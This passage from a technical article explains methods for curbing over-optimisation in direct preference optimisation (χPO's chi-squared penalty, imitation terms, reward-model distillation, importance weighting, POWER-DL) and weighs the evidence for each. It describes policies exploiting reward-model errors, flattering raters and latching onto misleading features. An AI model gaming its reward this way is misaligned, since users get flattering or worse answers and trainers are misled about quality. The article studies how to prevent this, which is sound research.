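The method also clips m so that it can't exceed twice the largest possible reward in either direction. The extra z comes from adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty in the RLHF objective:

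χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · Σ π_ref(y|x) · (z − 1)²

Suppose the chosen and rejected answers each start at 0.5%. Training raises the chosen answer to 50%, making it 100 times as likely, and leaves the rejected one alone. All other answers together drop from 99% to 49.5%. The two penalties, before multiplying by β, are

KL = 0.5·log 100 + 0.495·log 0.5 ≈ 1.96

χ² = ½·(0.005·99² + 0.99·0.5²) ≈ 24.6

With β = 0.1, the KL penalty is 0.20 points of reward and the chi-squared penalty is 2.46. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the change can raise the reward by at most about half a point. The gain from an overrated answer could therefore exceed the KL penalty but not the chi-squared one.

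The extra term also makes training slow down much sooner. To reach a margin of 1 without changing the rejected answer's probability, DPO has to make the chosen answer about 22,000 times as likely, while χPO has to make it only about 9 times as likely.

#### Why the chi-squared term gives a guarantee

A reward function fitted to preference data should be fairly accurate on the kinds of answer in the data. Let ε be its typical (root-mean-square) error on the reference policy's answers. Under a new policy, each answer's error counts z times as much as before, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

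average error under π ≤ ε · √C, where C = E[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], with y sampled from π

C equals 1 + 2χ², so it is about 50 in the example, and the average error could be seven times ε. The chi-squared penalty grows in proportion to C, while the possible error grows only with its square root, so for a large enough move the penalty always exceeds the possible gain from the error. The KL penalty does not guarantee this. If an answer goes from one in a billion to half of all answers, the KL divergence is only about 10 nats, but C is about 250 million.

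Huang and colleagues use this to prove that χPO's shortfall against any comparison policy is at most a constant times √(C/n), where C now measures how poorly the data cover that policy and n is the number of pairs. χPO can therefore compete with any policy that the data cover well, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy it might have chosen.

The χPO paper illustrates the difference between DPO and χPO with an example that has four possible answers. In one version, the reference policy gives a safe answer worth 0.5 half the time, two rare answers 0.5% of the time each, and a worthless answer the rest of the time. One rare answer is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. The data happen to include neither rare answer, and the fitted reward swaps their values. With β = 0.1, DPO's solution gives the worthless rare answer 60% of the time and earns an average true reward of 0.20,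 below the reference policy's 0.26. χPO's solution gives that answer 3% of the time and earns 0.47.

#### What the guarantee assumes

χPO's added term has almost no effect when an answer becomes less likely, because z is then close to zero. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 2 nats and the rejected answer's by 12, the margin with β = 0.1 is 1.00 for DPO and 1.01 for χPO. The loss on that pair still doesn't determine which answers gain the lost probability.

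The proof covers this gap with two assumptions. The first is that the rated answers come from the reference policy, so common answers should appear in the data. The second is that the implicit rewards of any two possible answers differ by a limited amount, so rare answers can't gain too much. Many real datasets, including OLMo 3's, break the first assumption because their answers come from other models.

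The best β also depends on unknown quantities, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data. The guarantee also requires preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have such a guarantee for preferences that no set of scores can describe.

In their experiment, a small β hurt χPO much less than DPO, but χPO still over-optimised. With β = 0.05, its win rate fell from 56.5% to 48.0% after four passes. It also stayed much closer to the reference policy than DPO at the same β, so some of its advantage may come from a tighter constraint. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence would help show how much. χPO needs almost no more computation than DPO.

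### Adding an imitation term

DPO can lower its loss while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, counter this by adding ordinary supervised training on the chosen answer:

loss = −log σ(m) − η·β·log π(chosen|x)

Here m is DPO's margin and η sets the strength of the imitation term. SLiC-HF had already used a similar term to limit drift, but Liu and colleagues give it a theoretical justification.

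In their smallest example, the only label prefers answer a to answer b, and nobody has rated c. For DPO, a policy that gives a and c 50% probability each fits the label as well as one that always gives a, but the imitation term favours the policy that always gives a. Raising β wouldn't have this effect, because for any one pair β changes the size of DPO's update but not its direction.

#### Why imitation counts as pessimism

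The justification starts with a contest between the policy and an adversary. The policy maximises reward minus the usual KL penalty. The adversary picks a reward function that fits the labels reasonably well but scores the policy's answers as low as possible relative to the chosen answers. A policy that does well in this contest doesn't rely on high scores that the labels don't support.

Suppose the adversary can move first without changing the result. The policy's best response to a reward function r then earns β·log Z(x), as in the derivation of DPO. Subtracting the reward of a chosen answer y gives

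β·log Z(x) − r(x, y) = −β·log π(y|x) + β·log π_ref(y|x)

The last term doesn't depend on the policy in training, so only the loss for imitating y remains. Liu and colleagues prove that the policy winning the original contest falls short of any well-covered policy by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs.

The weak step is the change in who moves first, which requires the set of possible reward functions to be convex or nearly so. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this. Huang and colleagues extend their four-answer problem into a counterexample where the imitation term has the same value for the right and wrong policies. This rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that the term fails in real models, because the counterexample allows only two policies and real models can represent many more.

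Liu and colleagues tested the method on two versions of Zephyr, a family of open chat models with about 7 billion parameters. They report better results than DPO on prompts like those in training and on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. The chosen answers also lost much less probability than under DPO. The method adds a setting to tune, and it pulls the policy towards the dataset's answers even when the policy could write better ones.

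*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) instead penalises an answer outside the preference pair, the one the reference policy gives when it always picks its most probable next token. The penalty varies with the policy's margin on the pair. The method gives training a signal about one more answer per prompt, but all other answers outside the pair remain unrated, and the penalised answer may sometimes be good.

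### Distilling a reward model into the policy

Fisch and colleagues bring back the separate reward model but not the reinforcement learning. They train a reward model on the preference pairs, use it to score the answers, and fit the policy's implicit reward to the scores. For two answers y1 and y2, the loss is

[r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) − β·(log z1 − log z2)]²

where z1 and z2 are the two answers' probability ratios. If the reward model scores one answer 0.7 points above the other, the loss pulls the margin to 0.7 and then stops. DPO would keep widening the margin if the pair had only one label, and IPO would aim for the same margin on every pair.

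If the training pairs cover every prompt and every possible answer, the policy that minimises this loss is also the best RLHF policy for that reward model. Real data never cover everything, but developers can add more pairs cheaply because the pairs don't need human labels. The method needs a reward model and one round of scoring before training, but the policy doesn't have to generate answers during training.

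A single reward model can still be wrong, so the researchers also use a set of them. Training moves the policy towards whichever reward model in the set it already matches best, and a KL penalty discourages it from abandoning the reference policy's answers. In theory, this maximises the policy's improvement according to the least favourable reward model in the set.

#### A test with skewed data

To test robustness, Fisch and colleagues relabelled the Reddit comparisons with a gold reward model, then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs. The share of pairs in which the longer summary won ranged from 20% to 80% across the sets. They trained policies from PaLM 2-XS, a Google model, and scored new summaries with the gold model.

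The gold model tended to favour longer summaries, so the hardest training sets were those where shorter ones usually won. When longer summaries won half the pairs or fewer, every version of distillation beat DPO and IPO, and a set of five reward models generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the pairs, a single reward model did best. Adding only the KL penalty to DPO did not improve on distillation, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the reward model's scores.

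The five reward models had learned from subsets with different length biases, and the policy often matched a model whose bias was opposite to that of the policy's own training data. The researchers varied the length bias because they knew that length was the problem. They saw no gain when they replaced the five models with checkpoints from a single reward model's training.

Without the deliberate skew, the benefit was small. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, a Gemini model preferred the five-model version's answers 49.7% of the time and DPO's 46.9% of the time.

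Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, also distils a separate preference model into the policy, and reports results comparable to iterative DPO with about 42% less training time. His controlled experiments suggest that the preference model is a key reason iterative methods do better. This doesn't fit easily with the experiments of Tang and colleagues, where offline training on shuffled online data brought little improvement on most datasets, even though a preference model had labelled the data.

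### Weighting pairs by what the policy now writes

Nguyen and colleagues blame over-optimisation largely on the growing difference between the dataset's answers and the policy's own. Their repair uses importance weighting, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution from samples of another. It multiplies each pair's loss by

w = [π(chosen|x)/π_ref(chosen|x)] · [π(rejected|x)/π_ref(rejected|x)]

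A pair of answers gets more weight if the policy has become more likely to write them, and less if it has become less likely to.

The weight can distinguish two policies that have the same DPO loss. If the chosen answer gains 5 nats and the rejected one loses 5, w is 1. If the chosen answer loses 2 nats and the rejected one loses 12, w is e^(−14), or less than one in a million. The pair then has almost no further influence, provided that training treats w as a fixed number at each step. This stops the pair from pushing the policy further away, but it doesn't bring the policy back. The weights also give no information about answers that are missing from the data.

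Importance weights can also be extremely large. If both answers gain 5 nats, the pair counts 22,000 times as much as it did at the start and can outweigh the rest of the batch. Nguyen and colleagues cap the weight to prevent this, which makes training steadier but the estimate less exact.

In an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, importance weighting reportedly beat the other regularisers and effectively resolved over-optimisation. That is a strong conclusion to draw from such a small model.

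### Two ways that thin data can mislead

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes poor answers that look good by chance from good answers that look bad by chance. Both happen when the data contain too few comparisons.

Suppose a poor answer would lose to a good one 80% of the time, but the dataset compares them only once. The poor answer then has a 20% chance of winning. If it wins, training can promote a poor answer that the starting model rarely writes, or make the model unlearn a good answer that it already writes most of the time. Extra caution about rarely rated answers helps with the first problem, but it can worsen the second if the good answer is also rarely rated.

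Their method, POWER-DL, combines a cautious estimate of reward with labels that change during training. A label can be any number between 0 and 1, giving the probability that one answer is better. With a DPO-style loss, the pull on the margin is proportional to

label − σ(m)

Training on a preference pair stops changing the policy once the pair's label matches the policy's own prediction. If labels gradually move towards those predictions, a pair that the data cover well can still change the policy before its label has moved much. When the data barely cover a pair, its label reaches the policy's prediction first, so the policy stays near its starting point.

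KL and chi-squared penalties restrain the policy even where the data are plentiful, whereas Rashidinejad and Tian aim to restrain it only where the data are untrustworthy. Two settings control the balance between the two kinds of error, and the right balance depends on how good the starting model is compared with the preference data.

### How strong is the evidence?

Gao and colleagues set the standard for measuring over-optimisation by tracking a gold score as the KL divergence grew. The tests of these repairs vary in how close they come to that standard.

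| Repair | Model | Measure of quality | What the test varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | Pythia 1B | GPT-4o | β and length of training, with KL recorded |
| Imitation term | Zephyr, about 7B | Includes two chat benchmarks | Starting model and dataset |
| Distillation | PaLM 2-XS | Gold reward model | Length bias in the data |
| Importance weighting | Llama-3.2-3B | Gold reward model | Length of training, with KL recorded |

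The importance-weighting experiment fits this question most closely. The χPO experiment comes next, but it used a language model's scores instead of a gold score. The distillation experiment used a gold score but tested robustness to skewed data, so it doesn't show how quality changes as the policy drifts.

All of these results come from the teams that proposed the methods. The ideas behind them have some outside support. According to Fisch and colleagues, two other groups independently proposed the same squared loss and found it effective, and Liu and colleagues name two earlier methods with similar imitation terms. But none of this work repeats the original experiments, and a developer would learn more from one study that tuned every repair equally and compared them at the same KL divergence.

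### When the labels themselves are wrong

The guarantees for χPO and the imitation term define true quality as the reward function behind the labels. If raters consistently prefer flattery, a policy that flatters them counts as a success under these guarantees. Importance weighting changes how much each label counts but not which answer it favours. Changing labels can soften a mistake on a pair with little data behind it, but a mistake that many raters share will have plenty of data behind it.

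A stronger penalty doesn't prevent much of the amplification. In the earlier example of a 60–40 preference for long answers, χPO's solution with β = 0.1 makes about 92% of the answers long, compared with 98% for DPO. The chi-squared penalty is designed to stop rare answers from becoming common, so it has little effect on long answers, which started at 50% and could at most double in probability.

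Distillation leaves more room for correction, because developers can train the reward model on better labels or remove a known bias from its scores. However, in Fisch and colleagues' test, only the selection of pairs was skewed and every label agreed with the gold model, so the test shows resistance to an unrepresentative sample, not to false labels. Using a set of reward models doesn't solve the problem of false labels if they all learn from the same raters. Ono and colleagues cite a study of reinforcement learning in which policies still exploited misleading features that every reward model in the set had learned.
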